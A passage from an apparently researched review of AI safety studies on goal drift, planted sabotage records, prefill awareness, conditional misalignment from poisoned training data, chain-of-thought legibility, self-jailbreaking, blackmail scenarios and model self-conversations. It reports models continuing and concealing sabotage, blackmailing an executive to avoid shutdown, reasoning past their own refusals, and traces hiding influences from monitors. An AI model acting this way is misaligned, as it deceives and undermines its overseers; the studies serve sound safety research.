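| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | Yes |
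| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Each trading test used ten random seeds, or fewer in the 16-step version, and the same model often behaved differently from run to run. The first column also depends on a single run by GPT-4o mini, so another drifted run might have changed the ranking.

Menon and colleagues tested whether models drifted because they failed to prioritize the system prompt over other text. They added a user message that directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the worst at resisting an inherited record. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they changed goals promptly when the researchers edited the system prompt. Resistance to drift must therefore depend on more than prioritizing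 the system prompt.

### Knowing the goal without acting on it

Many of the models that scored badly after a takeover could state the correct goal. In one run on its own record, Qwen3-235B wrote that it was now in the profit phase and that environmental considerations were not its responsibility. It listed two low-emission stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. It put its new money into the fastest-growing stock. After the 32-step takeover, most models likewise bought the right stocks every quarter without selling the old ones.

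Part of the explanation is how the score works. Suppose the budget is the same every quarter, prices don't change, and GPT-4o mini bought only low-emission stocks for 42 quarters. A successor that then makes ten perfect purchases and sells nothing would still have 81 per cent of the portfolio (42/52) in the wrong stocks. If GPT-4o mini had run for only 26 quarters, the figure would be 72 per cent (26/36). Menon and colleagues found higher drift after the longer first phase, but on these assumptions some of that increase would occur even if the longer record had no extra influence on the successor.

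Menon and colleagues also considered whether unclear instructions explained the failure to sell. Their system prompt, unlike the older one, explicitly told the agent to reallocate its previous investments. In the takeover after pressure, that instruction made GPT-5-mini return to the goal consistently, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all. They count the failure to sell as goal drift because the requirement was explicit and the same models recovered fully in other settings.

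The earlier experiment with an emptied context suggests a better explanation, which is that the agents were imitating a procedure. Agents given the same stocks without the record did not become worse at selling as the first phase grew longer. An agent in the first phase has little reason to sell, so its record mostly shows it checking the list, buying something and ending the quarter. A successor could copy that routine while applying the new goal to what it buys. A model that had adopted low emissions as its goal would have put the new money into low-emission stocks too.

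### A model's own record under a changed goal

For the test in the table's last column, each model maximized profit for 15 steps. Without announcing the change, the researchers then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, and the same model continued for ten more steps. They had expected a model's own text to be especially persuasive, because earlier studies suggested that advanced models can recognize and favour their own output.

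Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually changed course. In one run, it reviewed its holdings, wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell them all. This conclusion was reasonable because the edited context contained no sign that the goal had ever been different. The other two models may not have noticed the edit, or may have decided that the long record was the better guide.

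The test does not show whether authorship matters, because no model continued an equivalent record written by someone else. If anything, the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash is a counterexample to the researchers' expectation, since it copied GPT-4o mini's drift but abandoned its own earlier goal at once. However, the two tests differed in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models returned to the insurance rule, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably in the version with pressure. Harmlessness training would presumably favour treating the sickest first, yet most models still dropped that goal. An inherited record evidently has less influence in some tasks than in others,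 perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### Sabotage that someone else started

None of the goals in these simulations was itself misconduct. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Claude models would undermine safety research while working as agents inside an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the study and published a summary under the same title. In each of the 297 scenarios, the agent carried out a whole research task by itself. Some of the research threatened the model's own continued operation.

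Without prompting, none of the four models sabotaged anything. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers found that these were grading mistakes. The institute's earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, also found no confirmed sabotage, though two older Claude models often refused to do the safety work.

For the second test, the researchers had another model write realistic records of an agent that reasoned about sabotaging the research and began to do it. They cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested models as their own task history. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage for 7 per cent of these inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 3 per cent. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of inputs, so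 the difference between 3 and 4 per cent may be meaningless.

Another possible explanation for Opus 4.7's result is that the model suspected it was being tested. It raised this possibility unusually often without being asked, and models may behave better when they suspect a test. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

When the record contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on with it, the model's reasoning didn't match its output in 65 per cent of cases, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Typically it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. The institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview's rate was so much higher. The planted records showed covert work, so some of the concealment could be imitation, but the other models imitated it much less.

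### Whether a model can tell that its record is planted

In any test of this kind, the model may notice the forgery and react to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster video games. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way in seven phrasings. Then they planted text arguing for one option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn.

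They measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether any of its previous text had been inserted. They counted the model as resisting if its final answer moved away from the planted position, whether or not it noticed anything odd. When the planted text opposed its preferences, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that text it had written itself was inserted. With planted reasoning, it detected about 35 per cent of cases and resisted in 48.6 per cent.

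Detection and resistance often came apart in Claude Opus 4.5:

| Where the text was planted | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance also depended on different cues. When another model rewrote the planted reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mostly on the content. Across the eight models in the main comparison, planted text that argued against the model's usual preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32. A model can therefore abandon a planted position because it normally prefers something else, without recognizing the text as foreign.

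Wang and colleagues also tested records of serious misconduct, similar to those in the sabotage study. When asked about the earlier turns, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of the planted records. This figure has no matching false-positive rate. Calculating one would require records of serious misconduct that the model really had written, which are hard to obtain. A model that disowned anything that reflected badly on it could reach 88 per cent without being able to recognize its own work.

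Other results make that a serious possibility. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming runs as their own when the runs had succeeded than when they had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its successful runs. Claude Opus 4.5 also tried to identify who had written another model's messages by using hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to them.

Models rarely mentioned planted text unprompted. When the researchers replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked only for a continuation, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only models that ever remarked on the replacement. Kirk and colleagues found low awareness of planted text in all four of their models, which did not include Opus 4.5. They had also repeatedly refined their sabotage records to make them realistic. The 88 per cent figure is therefore not a reason to dismiss their results,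 but it shows why every study of this kind needs to check whether its own models notice the planted text.

### From planted records to self-written ones

If an experimenter planted a record that matched a self-written one token for token, the model would assign the same probabilities to every continuation, because it has no separate memory of what it wrote. Planted and self-written records can lead to different behaviour only because they are different texts. For records r that contain the start of some misconduct, the probability that a run contains such a start and the model continues it is

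$$P(\text{start and continue}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{continue} \mid r)$$

where P(r) is the probability that the model would write r. An experimenter who plants records measures the second factor, but averages it over a different set of records, chosen by an editor or another model.

Using a record written by another model could make the measured rate of continued sabotage too low. Such a record has an unfamiliar style and shows conduct the tested model usually avoids, and either feature may lead it to stop. A model would write its own record of sabotage only if something in the task or its reasoning had already led it to begin. That cause would probably still be in the context, making the model more likely to continue.

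The measured rate could also be too high if the planted records put the model in situations it would never create itself. This is hard to check when sabotage is rare. Even if 300 independent runs contained no sabotage, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. If the model began sabotage in 1 per cent of runs, it would go on to continue it in 7 runs out of 10,000 at a continuation rate of 7 per cent, and in 70 at a rate of 70 per cent.

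The problem largely disappears when a real system passes work from one model to another, because the successor then inherits a record it didn't write, as in the trading takeovers and the sabotage test. The institute gives this as one reason for running the sabotage test. The remaining task is to make the planted records resemble those that would occur in practice.

### Examples to consult and examples to continue

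Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied how the presentation of bad text changes its effect. They gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, most on unrelated subjects such as wishes and philosophy. Previous work had found that such examples can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

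Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's replies than when it appeared as documents, where the rate stayed below 1 per cent. The researchers then varied the presentation of the financial advice step by step. When they presented it as a log of an assistant's answers, 3.9 per cent of the model's replies were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52.3 per cent. The same request raised the rate for documents from 0 to 68.0 per cent.

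These logs were inside a single user message, so they could be identified as a transcript supplied by someone else. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues put the advice into real earlier assistant turns or into tool results. When asked to continue, Gemini followed the advice in both places, while xAI's Grok 4.1 largely resisted it in tool results. Several other frontier and open models had shown no difference between examples and documents.

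The susceptible models followed bad text in the context only when they also had a reason to treat it as a pattern for their own replies. A request to keep the same attitude and decision rule is a very direct reason, and a model that complies with it is partly following instructions. An agent taking over an unfinished run has a weaker reason, since its job is to continue from where the record stops. This may help explain why Qwen3-235B resisted 30 steps of hostile emails, which were messages to consider, but went along with GPT-4o mini's trades, which appeared as its own previous decisions.

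### Misconduct that comes from training

All the experiments described so far put the bad behaviour into the context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put it into the training data and then looked for contexts that brought it out. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them ordinary and 20 per cent for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall, so the model had not broken down in general.

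They found the same pattern with insecure computer code. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as a Python string, the rates were 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, even with only 20 per cent insecure code in training.

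Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples improved the models' behaviour on standard questions, but cues related to code could still trigger misconduct. Another remedy, in which the training prompts present the bad behaviour as acceptable, left similar triggers behind. These triggers were fewer or less effective when the models had trained on their own output or on examples with reasoning, but some remained.

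These results complicate the idea that unintended goals should appear in the situations that training covered least. The misconduct appeared in contexts that resembled the harmful part of the training data, while the harmless part had taught the models to behave well elsewhere. A long agent run could contain such a resemblance during an ordinary programming task, or lack one despite being unlike anything in training.

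### Imitation or a disposition from training

Of the four tests for telling imitation from an unintended goal, the authorship test is the hardest to apply here, because none of these studies keeps a long record of misconduct the same and changes only who appears to have written it. Liu and colleagues came closest by moving identical advice between the assistant's turns and the tool results. Changing the label affected Grok's reaction but mostly didn't affect Gemini's, so even this narrower test gives different results for different models.

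In the trading simulation, agents that had spent the first phase pursuing profit drifted towards profit, and agents that had inherited a low-emission record drifted towards low emissions. If the drift came from an aim learned in training, it should have gone the same way in both cases. The large scores under pressure from environmental messages may be an exception, since they could reflect a preference for low emissions, but the researchers never compared equally persuasive messages for the two goals.

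Most of the agents still used their tools, compared growth rates and placed valid orders, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the takeovers. The trend also disappeared when the researchers emptied the context. Together, these results make imitation the best explanation for most of the drift in the trading runs.

The sabotage study is less clear-cut. No model began sabotage on its own, which suggests that the continuation depended on the planted record. But the models continued it at different rates and concealed it at very different rates, so their training evidently affects how they respond to such a record. The models could differ in how readily they copy, how well they recognize misconduct or how they react to a suspected test, without necessarily differing in their goals.

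Only Dubiński and colleagues can trace misconduct to training with confidence, because they chose the training data. They showed that their models tend to give harmful answers when certain cues appear, but not that the models pursue a particular aim over many steps. The cues were also in the prompts, whereas in a self-generated context the model would have to write them itself. A direct test would give one of their models a harmless prompt and a long task that eventually requires it to write a Python template. If its conduct then changed, the template it wrote would be the cue, and training would be the cause.

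## Evidence from chains of thought

Thinking models resisted errors in the running-sum test, but the software deleted their earlier reasoning, so the test did not show what happens inside a long reasoning trace.

As a model's weights change during training, the language of its reasoning can move away from ordinary English, which researchers call language drift. This is easy to confuse with drift within a context, in which the content of a single reasoning trace can become unusual while the weights stay fixed.

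### How training changes the language of reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose final answers a program can check. The reward depends only on the answer, so nothing in it favours a trace that people can read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned this observation into theorems. They define language drift as

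$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

where P gives the probability that people would write trace z and answer y for prompt x, and π gives the model's probability for the same text. The quantity inside the brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people might write.

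The reward depends on the probability of the right answer, summed over all traces that lead to it. Training can move probability between these traces without changing that sum, so it can push the probability of a human-sounding trace towards zero without lowering the reward. Language drift therefore has no upper limit.

Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because it trains the model on whole traces. Let C be the model's loss at the start and d the smallest probability that the training distribution gives to any combination of prompt, trace and answer, which Sullivan and Koller assume is above zero. If the loss never rises, the probability of any text can fall only so far, and drift can't exceed C/d. But this bound is enormous, since d is at most 10^−500 for texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The theorem concerns what the two objectives allow, and Sullivan and Koller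 note that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the traces, so the proof doesn't show that capable models must become unreadable. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they would. If the model gives the wrong answer once in 100 attempts, its drift is 0.14. If it does so once in a million attempts, its drift is 1.06, and drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if a trace used to lead to a wrong answer and now leads to a right one, its meaning must have changed. That is plausible for problems people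 can't solve, but less so when people merely make slips.

The theorems only establish what can happen, so Sullivan and Koller also ran experiments to find out when it does. They expected language drift on tasks that a model can't already do, because the model has to discover new behaviour and may pick up new ways of writing in the process. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using each method with five random seeds. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the answer from the fragment without seeing the question.

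| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.01 |

The last column compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy, and a negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow. Only Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, showed no loss of readability. All three untrained models tended to invent further questions after answering the first, and much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop doing this. The starting figures count a correct first answer even if the model then invented more questions.

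Llama and Gemma copies trained with different seeds were also worse at predicting each other's answers than fine-tuned copies were. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction, as one would expect if the wording was a by-product of training. But the evidence linking new tasks to drift comes from one dataset and from a comparison of Qwen with two other models, which differ from it in more than their starting accuracy.

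Much larger models write strange traces too. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 where fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" precede an ordinary remark about the final code. They also cite DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text more readable but lowered performance. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that several training set-ups produced accurate models whose traces contained nonsensical tokens, especially set-ups with a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely.

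### Whether illegible passages help

According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in a 2025 paper on illegible reasoning that frontier models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense within otherwise valid traces, and that removing it considerably harmed their performance. This is evidence that models may need passages that people can't read. If they do, forcing them to write clearly would make them worse at their tasks.

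Part of this result later failed to replicate. One of Jose's main examples was DeepSeek-R1, run through an outside hosting company. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different host. In both experiments, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was.

| | Original host | Second host |
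|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the original host, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces led to incorrect answers. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the error rate was 78 per cent with the original host and 48 per cent with the second host. The simplest explanation is that the original host was running a damaged copy of the model, and the gibberish reflected a loss of competence.

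Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thinks the results suggesting that models make some use of illegible text are interesting. An illegible passage could be less useful to a model than a clear one and still be better than nothing, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this. In another analysis by Jose, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness, although on many individual questions clearer traces did either better or worse than less clear ones.

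Strange wording in a chain of thought is poor evidence that a model has left its training distribution. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded thousands of traces in the same style, which would put that style within the training distribution however odd it looks to a person. The wording alone is also no evidence that the model has a goal.

### Reasoning into misconduct

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and were then further trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 harmful requests. After the reasoning training, the rate was 60 to 95 per cent, although nobody had tried to trick the models.

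In roughly 20 to 60 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, the trace contained a sentence that made the request seem acceptable. Typically, the sentence attributed a harmless purpose to the user or treated the question as hypothetical, although nothing in the request suggested either. In more than 85 per cent of the traces with such a sentence, the model had also recognized that the request was harmful. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95 to 99 per cent of them correctly.

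A model can therefore use its reasoning to override a limit it still recognizes, which resembles the step in Herd's argument where an agent's own thinking changes how it applies its training. To find out how much the trace contributed, Yong and Bach identified directions of activity in one of the models that corresponded to complying and to seeing a request as harmful. After the excuses, the model's activity moved towards compliance and away from perceived harm. Shifting it back towards perceived harm just after an excuse could restore refusals.

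The activity associated with compliance was already high at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. Many harmful answers also followed reasoning traces that contained no excuse for complying. The reasoning training had evidently made the model more compliant from the start, and the excuse was one way that tendency took effect. In another test, adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data raised refusals above 95 per cent on safety benchmarks.

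This kind of misconduct has a consistent direction, leaves the model's competence intact and comes from training, so it meets several of the conditions for an unintended goal. However, in each case the model is helping with the request in front of it. A general readiness to comply explains this without any aim that persists across conversations.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming puzzles that the models set for themselves, with a program checking the answers. In one chain of thought, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further study.

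The paper describes such traces as occasional and mentions "several instances", but the main text gives no rate. Each training step used a batch of 384 tasks, so 200 steps would involve about 77,000 responses. A few dozen alarming passages would be less than one per 1,000 responses. The true frequency could be higher, since the paper doesn't report a systematic search.

The reward for setting puzzles may also explain part of the wording. It was one minus the model's own average success rate on the puzzle, or zero if the model always or never succeeded. The model therefore earned the most for puzzles it usually failed to solve, and "outsmarting intelligent machines" describes that task in grandiose terms. The reference to less intelligent humans goes beyond what the reward required, but one sentence can't show whether the model would have acted differently without it.

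### Resampling from a point in the trace

A researcher can test whether a sentence matters by having the model write many different continuations from the point just before it, then comparing their outcomes with those that follow the original sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an invented scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails showing that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him.

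The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and resampled 100 times at every sentence. They kept the resamples in which the new sentence had a different meaning from the original. The importance of a sentence S is then

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid S\text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{outcome} \mid S\text{ kept})\,\big]$$

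where the outcomes range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and D_KL is the KL divergence again. Zero means that replacing the sentence makes no difference.

When researchers delete a sentence from a model's chain of thought, the model often restates the idea a few sentences later, which makes an influential sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea returned, and counted the attempts needed to get rid of it. They calculated the sentence's importance only from traces in which the idea never came back.

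Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival outweighs other ethical considerations, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their importance scores were between about 0.001 and 0.003. If a trace had an even chance of ending in blackmail, a score of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 4 percentage points in that chance. Sentences in which the model formed a plan mattered more, such as one proposing to email the executive and make clear that his affair would come out. Someone who read only the original traces would probably have concluded that the motive was self-preservation.

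However, the result measures only the effect of the sentences. Deleting a remark about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in the context, along with the system prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The remarks may have been a response to that instruction. A motive to survive could also have influenced the plan without the model stating it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether current models act to preserve themselves, since they examined only text. They still count it as evidence against the motive, because making the model dwell on survival didn't change what it did.

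They also edited traces by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different trace. All three kinds had average effects close to zero. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for resampled ones.

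A stock sentence about ethics inserted into a chain of thought may fit the surrounding reasoning badly, and the model then ignores or overrides it. A sentence sampled from the model at that point can instead refer to the plan under discussion. This difference strengthens the suspicion that experiments with planted records of misconduct underestimate how readily a model would continue its own misconduct.

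### Consistent and inconsistent errors

One sign of a stable unintended goal is that failures point the same way from run to run, as the CoinRun agent's did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested language models for this kind of consistency by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

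Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option, and it approaches 1 as the model's errors become less repeatable.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting measured. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the study also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar.

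This controls for the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't show that length makes errors less consistent. A run may be long because the model has already made a mistake and is trying to recover. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra text by itself made errors less consistent, incoherence should have risen.

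The effect of model size varied. On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on the easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also used teacher forcing to train small transformers to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a function, then let them continue from their own steps. Incoherence rose during each run. Larger models made smaller errors, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did. The models seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

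Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because nobody can reset its surroundings between attempts.

In these results, the direction of the errors became less predictable as reasoning got longer. This counts against a stable misgeneralized goal as the usual cause of failure on such tasks. If one goal drove the errors, repeated runs of the same task should have gone wrong in the same direction, and longer reasoning should have given the model more opportunity to pursue that goal.

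They do not exclude such a goal. Consider an agent that sabotages its task with probability q, always for the same purpose and in the same way, and otherwise does it correctly. If sabotage counts as 1 and correct work as 0, then

$$\text{error} = q = \underbrace{q^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = 1 - q$$

At a sabotage rate of 1 per cent, the agent's errors are 99 per cent incoherent by this measure, although every one of them serves the same goal. Because the measure compares separate runs, it can also miss an agent that adopts a different aim early in each run and pursues it consistently to the end. Bias does not prove that a model has a goal, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time.

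Several critics have objected to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post, argues that the technical definition is uninteresting and that the researchers switch between it and the ordinary meaning. One commenter on the post adds that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but objects that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models fits the results equally well.

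The objections to the definition matter most for the prediction Hägele and colleagues draw from it, that advanced AI will cause something like industrial accidents more often than it will consistently pursue a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. They also say their method doesn't cover open-ended goals well, since it needs a known target to measure bias against.

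### Causes that the trace leaves out

A trace can influence an answer without revealing why the model wrote the trace. To study this, Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points and, for each, chose a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

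Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the opening sentences of the trace and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose B, the hinted answer, so the trace carried the bias even without the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30 per cent less often in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. It suggests that a monitor checking a trace for lies may find only many slightly biased steps.

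Reading many traces can reveal an influence that isn't stated in any single one. In another experiment, a model judged the same CVs under names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. It almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the kinds of statement it made about the candidate accounted for an estimated 77.5 per cent, on average, of the difference in its decisions between Black women and white men. The mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

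The same method could in principle reveal an unintended goal, but only if the goal changes what the model writes. Some researchers have reported models that settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that doesn't affect it, and others have reported reasoning that never appears in the text. Sullivan and Koller therefore checked that their own models used their traces. The presence or absence of a bad motive in a trace is only weak evidence of whether one drives the model's behaviour.

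The task also affects how much a trace can reveal. Macar and colleagues point out that when a problem needs more computation than the network can do while producing one token, the model has to write down intermediate goals and conclusions. A one-line decision to approve a payment may need no written reasoning. Hiding the same payment from auditors over 200 steps would be much harder without writing down some of the plan, though language drift could still keep a human reader from recognizing it.

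## Transcripts of models talking to copies of themselves and to each other

A chain of thought is generated to answer a question, but when two instances of a model talk to each other without a task, their context contains no goal. If many such conversations still end the same way, the cause must be the model or the set-up, since no user steered them.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic ran this test on Claude Opus 4 and published the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most of the conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness,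 often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and messages that were blank or described silence.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that no one had trained the model to do it. An attractor state is a region of topic, style or behaviour where conversations from different starting points end up. Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100 per cent refers to the discussions of consciousness, and for the bliss state it wrote only "most". Some later accounts apply the figure to the bliss state, including a forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, which puts the rate at about 100 per cent.

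Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns show how uniform the conversations were. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. The emoji counts are less informative because one conversation can distort the average. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but about nine-tenths of those uses (2,725) were in a single conversation.

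When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

The bliss state also appeared in automated alignment tests that gave the model a specific role or task, sometimes a harmful one, so it does not require an empty prompt. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking, and Claude Opus 4 began by planning a network of darknet nodes and a way to launder cryptocurrency. Midway through, it drifted away from this harmful plan and wrote that the system's only purpose had always been to help people outgrow the need for control. It ended with short lines of Buddhist verse.

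### Later models end elsewhere

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of its models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, starting from variants of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
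| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of the card, estimates from a chart that the share for Claude Opus 4 was about 35 per cent. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 90 to 100 per cent, because a conversation can discuss consciousness at length and still have another main topic.

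The models also differed in small habits of style. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 used 0.2. Anthropic describes these differences as distinct "personalities" but is unsure whether they are more than trained stylistic tendencies.

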